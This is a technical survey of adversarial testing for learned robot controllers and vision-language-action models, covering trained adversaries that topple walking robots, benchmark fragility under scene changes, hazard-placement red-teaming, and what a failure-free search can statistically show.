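In the first experiment, the simple policy walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 meters per second, and the adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard tests that used the same range of forces: a constant random push, random pushes every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions every two seconds, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. The trained adversary made the robot fall every time, while none of the standard tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials.

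Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot. The volunteers used joysticks to push it and to change its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and three succeeded. Against those three, the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained an adversary that received no information about the joints and changed its output only five times a second. It toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average.

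The result shows that the weakness was hard to find by intuition, even in a policy trained without random pushes. But the volunteers were new to the task, while the adversary had already been trained in simulation, so an experienced developer with a week to work on it might have done better.

Shi and colleagues trained a similar policy with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a policy trained without random forces, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit still toppled it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated spacecraft trained with random disturbances. Its landings became less precise when an adversary chose disturbances from the same range.

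### Falls that need two kinds of disturbance

Shi and colleagues trained separate adversaries against the stronger policy, one for each kind of disturbance and one for each combination of them. Commands, orientation errors and forces on the feet did not make the robot fall when applied alone, but any two of them together did, as did all three. An engineer who tested each disturbance separately up to its limit would have concluded that the robot was safe within these limits.

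Real robots also often fall for several reasons at once. *SafeFall* (2025) uses hardware experiments to identify six main causes of humanoid falls and reports that they rarely occur alone. For example, a foot may slip during a control delay, or an outside force may coincide with sensor drift.

In simulation, the adversary also used the terrain. Near stairs, it turned the robot towards the edge and then toppled it there. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first. Nobody had programmed this tactic. It is an example of an unanticipated failure within the scope of the search, because the engineers had supplied both the stairs and the false commands, and the adversary discovered how to combine them.

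The attacks also worked on a conventional controller, which plans movements with an explicit physical model instead of a neural network. In simulation, Shi and colleagues used commands and orientation errors to topple a Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, running this controller.

### The attack on the physical robot

Engineers can't reproduce the simulated forces accurately on hardware, so Shi and colleagues used an adversary that controlled only the commands and the orientation error. They tested this adversary on the physical ANYmal on flat ground. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and they stopped the run before the robot hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees, it stayed up. The simulated robot also fell at 3 degrees and stayed up at 2.

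This is stronger evidence than a single matching fall, because the simulator also predicted roughly how large the error had to be to cause a fall. But the false orientation reached the controller through software, so the test checked the simulator's prediction of how the robot would move in response, not how a real sensor error would arise. The hardware test also did not cover forces on the feet, which depend on contact with the ground.

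Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such failures in operation is "non-negligible", because the robot's estimates can be wrong by almost 3 degrees. However, a fall also requires the errors to follow a particular course and to coincide with particular commands. Shi and colleagues did not estimate how often this happens.

### Why negating the task reward does not work

An obvious way to train an adversary is to give it the opposite of the controller's reward. Nobody would then have to define a failure, because anything bad for the robot would be good for the adversary. Shi and colleagues tried this and several other variants:

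| Adversary's reward | Iterations until training settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Without the torque term | 720 | Yes |
| Without the tilt and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| Without the penalty while the robot has not failed | 280 | No |
| Negated task reward | 320 | No |

Training on the negated reward led the adversary to make the robot walk badly rather than fall, because a robot that keeps struggling accumulates more penalties. Suppose a badly disturbed robot loses half a point per step and a run lasts 500 steps. The adversary gains 250 points if the robot staggers to the end, but only 25 if it falls after 50 steps, which ends the run.

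Otomo and colleagues also minimized the task reward, and their four-legged robot did tend to fall. The robot's reward included a fixed bonus at every step, so a fall that ended the run would have prevented it from earning any later bonuses. This probably explains the different result, and it means that whether a negated reward works can depend on a detail of the original reward.

Each training run settled on one way of attacking the robot, but Shi and colleagues obtained other failures by changing the weights. When they kept only the penalty for each step without a failure, the robot's body struck one of its front legs. When they gave the torque term a weight of 20, a knee motor exceeded its limit.

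### Pushes from one side, then the other

Shi and colleagues also attacked the simple policy, retrained it, and attacked it again. The first adversary could push the robot forwards, backwards and to one side, but not the other, and it learned to topple the robot. After retraining the controller against this adversary, they trained a new one that could push to both sides. The new adversary toppled the retrained robot, mostly with pushes in the direction that the first had not been allowed to use.

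In a second version, the gap was in the controller's training, which had included random pushes only within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind. The first adversary toppled the robot with pushes to one side. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes better but was still vulnerable to pushes to the other side, which a second adversary used. After another round of retraining, it resisted pushes to both sides better.

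In both versions, the researchers had built in the gap and knew where it was. The experiments show that repeating a search can uncover a remaining weakness once the search space includes it.

### Feeding failures back into training

To strengthen the Miki policy, Shi and colleagues continued its training with all three kinds of disturbance. In simulation, a robot had a 5 percent chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this chance low because a robot that the adversary topples too often can learn to move too cautiously.

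Retraining changed the robot's average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 meters per second on four kinds of terrain. Average joint torque fell by 1.76 newton-meters on rough ground and changed by less than half a newton-meter on the other terrains. In hardware tests on a wet, slippery whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance under the original policy but recovered under the retrained one.

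Other teams use far more failure data. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a system that repairs robot policies in simulation, draws its training data equally from the original demonstrations and the corrective examples so that the policy keeps its earlier skills.

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, trained simulated ships entirely on the output of a search. Their specification covers situations in which one ship must give way to another. In each round, the program sets up 16 new encounters and searches for movements of the other ship that make the current policy break a rule, while the other ship obeys its own rules. The results replace the oldest scenarios in a pool of 1,024, and the policy trains on scenarios drawn from this pool. The comparison policy trained on random encounters.

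| Measure | Random training | Falsification-driven training |
|---|---|---|
| Reached its goal, random encounters | 75% | 44–47% |
| Followed the rules when they applied, random encounters | 78% | 89–90% |
| Followed the rules when they applied, scenarios from the search | 36% | 72–73% |

The ranges cover three search algorithms, which performed about equally well. Ships trained on the search results followed the rules more often but made wider evasive turns and reached their goals much less often. The heavy use of search results may partly explain these drawbacks, but the task and the reward also differ from those for ANYmal. Müller and colleagues also trained all the ships with settings they had tuned for the comparison policy.

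In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) alternated between training the adversary and training the controller. The adversary could distort a Unitree G1's observations, its map of the ground, its actions and its motor torques, but to limit how often it intervened, it was penalized for every step in which it did so. It learned to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the transition from flat ground to stairs.

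A policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4 percent of simulated runs with random disturbances, but in none against the adversary. The policy trained against the adversary succeeded in 97.4 percent of runs with random disturbances and 95.7 percent of runs against the adversary. When Zhang and colleagues used an adversary that interfered at every step, the resulting policy was overcautious. When trained at the stronger disturbance levels, it did worse in undisturbed simulations than the policy trained with random disturbances.

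Each policy also made 20 runs on each of five terrains with a real G1. The policy trained with random disturbances completed 64 of its 100 runs, and the one trained against the selective adversary completed 90. On stairs, the success rate rose from 45 to 85 percent. The first policy often tripped on thin ridges where two terrains met, which barely showed up on the robot's map, while the second usually coped with them. Training against simulated disturbances can therefore prevent some real falls that nobody reproduced exactly in the simulator.

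### Does retraining remove a failure or move it?

A policy that resists the adversary it trained against may still fail against a new one. A better test is to freeze the retrained policy and train another adversary from scratch. When Shi and colleagues did this with the Miki policy, the new adversary could not make the robot fall in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees and an operator pushing the robot during the hardware test. This suggests that retraining had removed the weakness within these limits, but it doesn't prove it, because training can produce an adversary with a poor strategy when a better one exists.

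The same test gave a less encouraging result in simulated contests between two players. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), retraining cut an adversary's win rate from 87 percent to around 10, but new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. The first adversary had made its opponent fall without touching it, and the new ones lay on the ground and tripped their opponents. Players retrained only against the adversary also lost the ability to deal with a normal opponent. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), programs that play the board game Go went through several rounds of attack and retraining, but a newly trained adversary could still exploit the final version.

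*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) reports that policies that had become more robust during retraining also resisted new adversaries, while the others remained vulnerable. One possible reason for these differences is that an adversary with a whole body or a whole Go board has many more ways to attack than one limited to small errors and weak forces. Nobody has tested this explanation by gradually loosening the limits on an adversary attacking a walking robot.

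Retraining can also fix individual failures without fixing their cause. Uesato and colleagues reran their final humanoid policies from the starting postures that had led to falls during training. One of the five policies no longer fell from any of those postures but still fell from others. The ship experiments don't show whether retraining fixed more than individual failures, because Müller and colleagues tested the finished policies on scenarios collected during training instead of running a new search against each policy.

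*OneSteer* reports that further training on 329 motions chosen by its ranking fixed 48 percent of the original policy's 501 failures. However, 12 percent of the failures disappeared when the original policy tried again, so the training accounts for only part of the improvement. The training also helped with families of skills it had left out. On 110 earlier failures from those families, the success rate rose to 48 percent, compared with 35 percent after training on randomly chosen motions.

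The retraining also introduced failures, at a rate of 1.8 percent. If this is the share of previously successful motions that failed after retraining, there were about 130 new failures, compared with about 240 repaired ones. Some of the new failures and some of the repairs were probably due to chance.

Instead of retraining the policy, a team can add a safety filter, which overrides actions that could lead to a failure. Because the filter leaves the policy unchanged, it cannot make the policy forget a skill. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot attacked by a trained adversary stayed safe in 16 percent of runs without a filter and in all 50 runs with one. A team that relies on a filter also has to search for failures of the filter itself.

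## Finding failures of robot arms that act from images and instructions

The adversary that toppled ANYmal set a handful of numbers, such as the force on a foot. A robot arm that acts on camera images and a written instruction can also fail because a bottle has an unusual neck, the light is blue, the bowl is a little further left, or someone words the request differently. No natural list of parameters covers these conditions. A search can make a push ten percent stronger, but a simulated bottle is a mesh of thousands of points, and moving them at random crumples the surface instead of producing another bottle. The wording of an instruction also has no magnitude that a search could increase.

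Before the search, someone therefore has to find a way to describe such changes with a few numbers or have another model propose them. The changes must also preserve the task. If the search moves the bowl away from the plate, the instruction "pick up the bowl next to the plate" no longer makes sense.

Many of these policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks trained first on images and text and then on recorded robot demonstrations.

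### How far benchmark scores fall

LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, is the usual test for vision-language-action (VLA) models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists several that score between 97 and 99 percent. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, scored 91.7 percent without training a policy, by looking up similar moments in the demonstrations and reusing the recorded actions.

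*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of four of the models for every change except image noise.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
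| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

Some of the camera changes were too large to call modest, as Fei and colleagues do. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or swung it around the scene by 15 degrees or more. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8 percent of the runs with a changed camera view.

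Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm, possibly because the controllers made little use of it. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the robot grasped at the empty spot.

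Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, and the combined success rate was consistently lower than it would be if the changes had independent effects. For example, if one change leaves 80 percent of the normal success rate and another leaves 70 percent, independent effects would together leave 56 percent.

Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80 percent success on the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks for a model trained only on the ordinary ones. Models are still weak on changes to the camera and starting pose. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scores 70 and 66 percent on these, compared with 80 to 98 percent on the other changes. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 falls from 63 to 29 percent as the camera shift increases from mildest to most severe, while paraphrasing the instruction makes almost no difference.

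All these failures occur in the simulator that produced the training demonstrations, so they do not come from a gap between simulation and reality. Finding them also required no search, because people chose the seven kinds of change after reviewing earlier tests, and only the size of the effects was unexpected.

### Zero successes in a second simulator

Moving a policy to another simulator changes the images, objects and contact physics at once. In *ROBOGATE*, a study from the company AgentAI, Kim (2026) fine-tuned Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO demonstrations. The model succeeded in 97.65 percent of LIBERO runs, which use MuJoCo, but in none of 68 pick-and-place scenes in Isaac Sim. Kim concludes that benchmark scores do not predict whether a model is ready for industrial use.

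The zero is hard to interpret because all seven learned models in the study scored zero, even in the 20 scenes with standard objects, ordinary lighting or centered placement. A faulty connection between the models and the simulator would produce the same result. The cameras, object meshes and layouts differed from LIBERO's. The fine-tuned model uses a front camera and a wrist camera, but Kim describes only one screen-capture camera in the simulator. Kim also converted every model's actions into arm movements with the same hand-set scale, and suspects that this scale was wrong for SmolVLA, which collided with something in 66 of the 68 scenes.

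Kim rules out a technical fault because a scripted controller completed all 68 scenes, but this shows only that the tasks were possible. The scripted controller doesn't have to interpret camera images, and its commands don't need the scaling that Kim applied to the learned models' actions, so a fault in the images or the scaling could still explain the models' failures. Rebuilding a LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim with the original camera views would help to distinguish such a fault from a real weakness in the models.

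The models may really be this fragile, since changing the camera alone reduced UniVLA's success rate to 4.3 percent. However, a score of zero everywhere doesn't identify the cause or help a search decide where to test next. ROBOGATE's search, which concentrates its tests where the success rate is between 30 and 70 percent, ran only on scripted controllers.

### Searching over object shapes

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for object shapes that make a policy fail. "Red teaming" originally meant having a team play the enemy to find weaknesses in a military plan.

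The search creates a new shape by moving a few handle points while anchor points stay in place. Each triangle of the object's mesh has a small matrix that records how the triangle stretches and turns. A program adjusts these matrices until the handles reach their new positions, and computes the rest of the surface to fit the matrices as closely as possible. The surface around a handle therefore bends smoothly instead of forming a spike. On a USB plug, closely spaced anchors preserve the part that has to fit into the socket.

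A vision-language model, GPT-4o, proposes the handles. It receives four views of the object with up to 25 numbered points, the points' coordinates and a description of the task. It returns groups of points with a note on what moving each group would do. For a bowl, moving one group would widen or narrow the rim. In response to a second prompt, the model ranks the groups by how realistic the new objects would look and how likely they are to make the policy fail.

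The search starts from a population of random handle movements. For each one, it deforms the object and lets the policy attempt the task in many parallel simulations with different starting positions. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, copies them, shifts some of the handles in each copy and repeats. Goel and colleagues score the outcome as

$$\text{drop} = \frac{S_0 - S_{\text{worst}}}{S_0},$$

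where $S_0$ is the success rate on the original object and $S_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest rate on any deformed one. A fall from 90 to 22.5 percent is a drop of 75 percent.

The tests covered policies for grasping 22 household objects, opening drawers and inserting a plug. The average drops ranged from 62 to 99 percent, depending on the task and on who chose the handles. With a limit on how far the handles could move on average, the drops were still 43 to 61 percent.

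These figures probably overstate the damage somewhat, because they come from the worst of many noisy measurements. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time on each of 200 shapes and gets 64 attempts per shape, the number Goel and colleagues used for the original objects. The lowest measured success rate would then be about 33 percent by chance alone.

New trials avoid this bias. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed four of the shapes and tested them with real robot arms.

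| Object | Original shape | Deformed shape | Trials per deformed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first deformation | 90% | 22.5% | 40 |
| USB plug, second deformation | 90% | 55% | 40 |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | 20 |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | 20 |

The policy had inserted the two deformed plugs in 25 and 45 percent of simulated attempts, close to the real results. Four shapes are too few to estimate what share of the simulated failures would recur in reality. The physical plugs also came from the same simplified meshes as the simulated ones, which removed one possible source of disagreement.

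After further training in simulation on a deformed plug, the policy inserted the real version of that plug in 90 percent of trials for the first shape and 82.5 percent for the second. Goel and colleagues tested each retrained policy only on the original plug and the shape it had trained on. They did not run a new search for failures.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

A physics simulator that also produces realistic camera images can take months to set up for a new workplace. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a program that needs no such simulator. It edits photographs from the robot's own cameras and estimates how often the policy would succeed in the edited scene.

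They first chose twelve conditions: three colors of light, three table colors, four distracting objects, a person standing close to the table, and a change in the table's height. For each condition, Google's Imagen 3, an image generator, edited photographs taken at the start of ordinary runs. It produced four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model picked the best or rejected them all. This gave 100 usable images per condition.

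RoboART then passes each image through the policy's network and compares the internal representation with those of the training images. If even the nearest training images are too far away, it flags the edited image as an anomaly. The threshold is set by the policy's normal success rate, about 65 percent here, so that RoboART flags about 35 percent of ordinary images. The prediction for a condition is

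$$\text{predicted success rate} = 1 - \text{share of edited images flagged}.$$

If RoboART flags 80 of 100 images with blue light, for example, it predicts a success rate of 20 percent.

Majumdar and colleagues checked RoboART's predictions for two grasping policies in more than 500 trials on a real arm. The average difference between predicted and measured success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. RoboART also ranked the conditions fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce success much more than having a person stand nearby. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate from about 65 percent to about 10 percent, although the training data contained objects in many positions.

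The researchers describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise of about 20 trials per condition. But if the true success rate is 50 percent, chance alone produces an average error of only about 0.09 in 20 trials. Noise could therefore explain most of the error for the first policy but only about half of it for the second.

RoboART cannot represent a condition that leaves the image unchanged, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Its lighting edits don't move the shadows, and because it edits each camera's image separately, an added trash can may have different shapes in the overhead and wrist views. It also uses only images from the first moment of a run, so it can miss problems that begin once the arm is moving. Video world models, which a later section covers, generate whole runs.

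Better editing might not help much, because unfamiliar images don't always lead to failure. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the anomaly detector real photographs of the twelve conditions, the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, though they used only about 20 photographs per condition.

The predictions still helped the researchers decide what data to collect. The researchers recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under other lights and table colors.

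### Placing a hazard where the arm will reach it

A robot arm can complete its task and still do damage along the way. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one object to a LIBERO scene, leave the instruction unchanged, and search for a position where the object leads the robot to perform a specified unsafe act. Some of these acts, such as a collision, are unsafe immediately, while others become unsafe through repetition or only after an earlier event.

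RedVLA first records ordinary runs and marks the places where the gripper travels, grasps or moves back and forth. It puts the new object in one of these places and checks, using one VLA model, that the unsafe act can occur and that the task is still possible. It then adapts the position to the model under test. After each run, it finds the point $\mathbf{x}^*$ where the gripper came closest to the object or, if the unsafe act is a wrong grasp, where the gripper closed nearest to it. It moves the object from its position $\mathbf{p}_k$ towards that point:

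$$\mathbf{p}_{k+1} = \mathbf{p}_k + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{x}^* - \mathbf{p}_k}{\lVert \mathbf{x}^* - \mathbf{p}_k \rVert}.$$

The step $\alpha$ is one centimeter, and RedVLA halves it if the object would overlap with something else. The search stops at the first unsafe act. Ten steps can move the object at most ten centimeters, so the initial placement matters a lot. Random initial positions worked clearly worse.

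| Model | Runs with the unsafe act |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% |
| π0 | 93.2% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% |

These rates come from scenes that the search had already adjusted, not from ordinary use. Before the adjustment, the scenes caused the unsafe act in 39 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model.

Within each family of models, the version that did better on ordinary tasks also took more unsafe actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following instructions more reliably may increase the risk. A simpler explanation is that a capable model is more likely than a weak one to reach the place where RedVLA has put the hazard.

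The researchers also tested π0 and π0.5 on real Franka arms. They put a knife on the object the robot was supposed to pick up, or stood cups along its path. In ten trials per task, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups more than 80 percent of the time. These results confirm the general pattern but give little evidence of whether the exact positions found in simulation would also cause failures in reality.

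An engineer could have predicted most of these failures. The researchers chose the hazards and defined the unsafe acts, and a policy that copies demonstrations is unlikely to learn to avoid a knife if no demonstration contains one. More surprisingly, in some scenes the models reached for the new object instead of doing the task, and almost no run succeeded.

### Collecting varied failures

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Q-DEG to search for scenes that make a policy fail in different ways. Q-DEG describes a LIBERO scene by 25 numbers, which set the positions of the objects, camera and light and the colors of the table and reflections. If a change contradicts the instruction, a program moves the objects just far enough for the scene to match the instruction again.

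Q-DEG sorts scenes by how the policy reacts to them. It records the network's activity just before the first action, reduces it to two numbers and places the scene in the matching cell of a grid. A scene scores well if the policy often fails in it, or if its cell contains few difficult scenes so far. People don't have to decide in advance which differences between scenes matter, but they still choose the 25 numbers.

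With 3,200 runs per model, Q-DEG found more varied scenes than random changes did, or a search that maximized only failures. For π0.5, the most robust of the three models, it also found more difficult scenes than either. Fine-tuning the models on their own successful runs in these scenes raised their average success rates on a mix of ordinary and difficult scenes by 4 to 18 percentage points, but lowered them on the ordinary LIBERO tasks alone by 2 to 7 points.

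Q-DEG gives a scene no credit if the policy fails in all four of its test runs, because the task may be impossible and there is no successful run to learn from. But a policy that succeeds 30 percent of the time in a scene still has a 24 percent chance of failing all four runs. A developer looking for the worst weaknesses would want to keep the scenes with four failures and check them separately.

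### Do generative models suggest what engineers would miss?

Goel and colleagues argue that choosing handle points by hand risks missing unintuitive failures. They compared handle points chosen by GPT-4o with those chosen by people, using the same search for both. The table shows the average drop in success rate.

| Task | Handles chosen by GPT-4o | Handles chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | 76% | 63% |
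| Opening drawers | 62% | 99% |
| Inserting a plug, policy receives positions | 67% | 74% |
| Inserting a plug, policy receives a 3D point cloud | 78% | 72% |

GPT-4o and people each did better on two of the four tasks. For the drawers, the handles GPT-4o chose also led to much more distorted shapes. Goel and colleagues found its suggestions unreliable for manufactured parts such as USB connectors, and let users choose the handles themselves there.

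The grasping experiments also tested handles picked at random from the candidate points. With the same search, the drop was 68 percent for random handles and 76 percent for GPT-4o's, so the model's choices helped, but random ones achieved most of the effect. None of these figures measures how novel the failures were. A shape may cause a larger drop for a reason that any engineer would have predicted, and people had already decided to vary shape.

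In the other studies, generative models had even less influence on what the researchers tested. Majumdar and colleagues chose the twelve conditions themselves and used Imagen 3 only to generate images of them. Fei and colleagues used language models to reword instructions, but in ways that people had specified.

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) relies more on its model, GPT-4o, which is given a picture of the scene and writes instructions that the robot should be able to carry out. In each round, the program generates several sets of instructions, keeps the most varied set, tests it, and adds the instructions that the robot failed to the prompt as examples for the next round. This can produce wordings that no engineer would have written down, although most engineers would list "unusual wording" as a condition to test.

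In a direct test, experienced engineers would list every condition they would check, without seeing the model's proposals. Researchers would then run the conditions on both lists and count the failures that only one list produced. Goel, Majumdar, Zhang and their colleagues did not make this comparison. Language models learn from text and images that people have produced, so their proposals seem more likely to include hazards that one team forgot than hazards that nobody has described.

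## What it shows when a search finds nothing

The value of a search that finds no counterexample depends mainly on how its runs were chosen. Random testing is slow to find rare failures, but it supports the clearest conclusion when it finds no failures.

### Independent random runs

Suppose a program draws each run's disturbances independently from the disturbance model, and each run fails with probability $p$. The probability that all $n$ runs succeed is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ clean runs, a tester can rule out any $p$ that would have given this result less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is

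$$e^{-pn} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 runs produce no failures, they support the claim that the failure probability is below 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true probability were higher, fewer than one in twenty batches of 3,000 runs would be clean. Making the same claim at 99 percent confidence takes about 4,600 clean runs. For a one-in-a-million failure, it takes about three million runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

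The count of successful runs starts again whenever the controller changes. If run 2,000 fails and engineers retrain the policy, the 1,999 earlier successes don't count toward the new policy's record.

The probability also holds only under the simulator and its disturbance model. Suppose a robot falls on every wet floor, and the model includes a wet floor in one run out of 10,000. A batch of 3,000 runs then has a 74 percent chance of containing no wet floor. If one floor in twenty is wet in the warehouse where it works, the robot will fall in 5 percent of its tasks, even though a test with no failures seemed to show a rate below 0.1 percent.

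ANYmal's simple policy did not fall in 1,000 random push trials, which supports a fall rate below 0.3 percent for pushes of that kind. The trained adversary's success against the same policy is consistent with this result, because random pushes very rarely have the timing that the adversary learned.

### Why the bound does not cover adaptive searches

An adaptive search chooses each run based on the earlier ones. Suppose it gets its lowest scores from pushes to the left and uses 2,900 of its 3,000 runs on them. If the robot falls only when pushed to the right on a slippery floor, at most 100 runs could have found the failure. The runs also don't follow the probabilities in the disturbance model. Importance sampling can correct for this because the probability of drawing each run is known, but most optimizers don't provide such probabilities.

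Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) write in *Part-X* that for almost all falsification methods, it is an open question what can be concluded when a search finds no failures, and that this hinders the use of these methods for certification. Some optimizers are proven to find the worst case if they run forever. Random sampling will also eventually hit any failing region with nonzero volume, so such a proof gives little information about a search that stopped after 5,000 runs.

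### Coverage measures and the stunt-driving study

Testers can also report how much of the search space their runs covered. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) compares two coverage measures on a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and continues forwards. The controller had a reported success rate of 90.11 percent on dry asphalt from a single starting condition.

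They ran it in the Carla simulator under 1,152 combinations of six parameters: the weather, the time of day, the wait before the maneuver, two thresholds at which the controller switches phases, and how long the run continued afterwards. The car completed the turn in 18.7 percent of the runs. In 16.9 percent, it had also stopped spinning and sliding enough for normal driving to resume.

The drop shows that the original tests did little to predict results under other conditions, but 16.9 percent is not the controller's success rate on the road, because every combination counts once, however unlikely it is. Changing the thresholds also changes the controller itself. No run was acceptable in six of the twelve threshold settings, while 56.2 percent were acceptable in the best one. The quarter of runs that began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road all failed, probably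 because the suspension was still settling, which may not happen in real driving. Time of day and the length of the run afterwards made almost no difference, so the study amounts to about 192 different tests with six runs each.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then checked how much of this an adaptive search would have found. The search began with the extreme values of each parameter, narrowed down the boundaries between success and failure, and stopped after 631 of the 1,152 combinations. One coverage measure, a weighted average of the share of each parameter's values that were tried, reached its maximum of 1. But four well-chosen runs could have achieved that, because no parameter had more than four values.

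The other measure is the share of the boundary that the search tested, which was 92.8 percent. The boundary consists of acceptable combinations next to unacceptable ones. This measure is more informative, but the researchers could calculate it only because they had already run every combination. The search missed 14 acceptable runs in two threshold settings where the controller rarely worked. All 68 combinations it tried in those settings failed. With a more reliable controller, the same search could miss a small group of failures among many successes.

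Whether a search finds failures also depends on the checker. The test software's built-in score measured the car's heading over the whole run and allowed an error of 25 degrees instead of 10. By that score, one threshold setting had the highest success rate, 54.2 percent, even though the car never completed the turn at that setting while the controller was active. The car typically reached only 158 degrees under the controller and drifted the rest of the way after the controller handed back control.

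Both J-turns that the researchers performed with a real car succeeded. But they chose conditions in which the simulator predicted success, and the car went less than half as fast as in the simulated runs used for comparison. The simulated car reached sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tire can produce on asphalt.

### Bounding the failing share of each region

Part-X, the method that Pedrielli and colleagues developed, divides the search space into boxes and estimates how much of each box fails. It starts with one box that contains the whole space and repeats these steps:

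1. It simulates a few settings spread across each undecided box, then uses Bayesian optimization to look for low robustness values there.
2. It fits a separate Gaussian process to each box and calculates a cautious range for the robustness values inside.
3. If the whole range is above zero, it labels the box safe. If the whole range is below zero, it labels the box failing.
4. It cuts every other box in two and continues until it runs out of simulations or the boxes reach a minimum size.

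Part-X keeps running some tests in the labeled boxes and withdraws a label if new results contradict it. Each box has its own model, so a jump in the score between two boxes harms the fit less than it would with a single smooth model of the whole space.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on the F-16 autopilot. The search could vary the plane's initial roll, pitch and yaw. They ran the search 50 times at each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per search, and compared the results with those of 250,000 random simulations.

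| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X searches that found a crash | Did random testing find a crash? | Estimated failing share | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | Yes | 687 per million | 702 per million |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | Yes | 4.9 per million | 12 per million |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | No | 3.3 per million | 9.3 per million |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | No | 3.1 per million | 8.8 per million |
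| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | No | 0.004 per million | 0.048 per million |

At 2,338.4 feet, a single search would have had a 92 percent chance of finding no crash, even though crashes were possible. Part-X still estimated that a small share of cases there would fail. *Inside the Box* (Khandait, 2022) points out that such estimates help even when a search finds nothing, because engineers can more thoroughly test the boxes that seem most likely to contain failures.

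There were probably no crashes to find from a starting altitude of 2,338.5 feet. The lowest altitude the searches recorded rose almost foot for foot with the starting altitude, from 0.04 feet below ground at 2,338.4 feet to 0.06 feet above ground at 2,338.5 feet. The estimate of 3.1 per million therefore seems conservative.

At 2,350 feet, the upper bound is about 250 times lower than the 12 per million that the $3/n$ rule gives for 250,000 random runs without a crash. Part-X can give a lower bound because it uses the scores as well as the verdicts. No simulated plane came within 11 feet of the ground. But as in ordinary Bayesian optimization, the model could miss a narrow pocket of crashes between the tested settings. The upper bound reflects how much the 50 estimates varied, so it would not reveal an error that all 50 searches shared.

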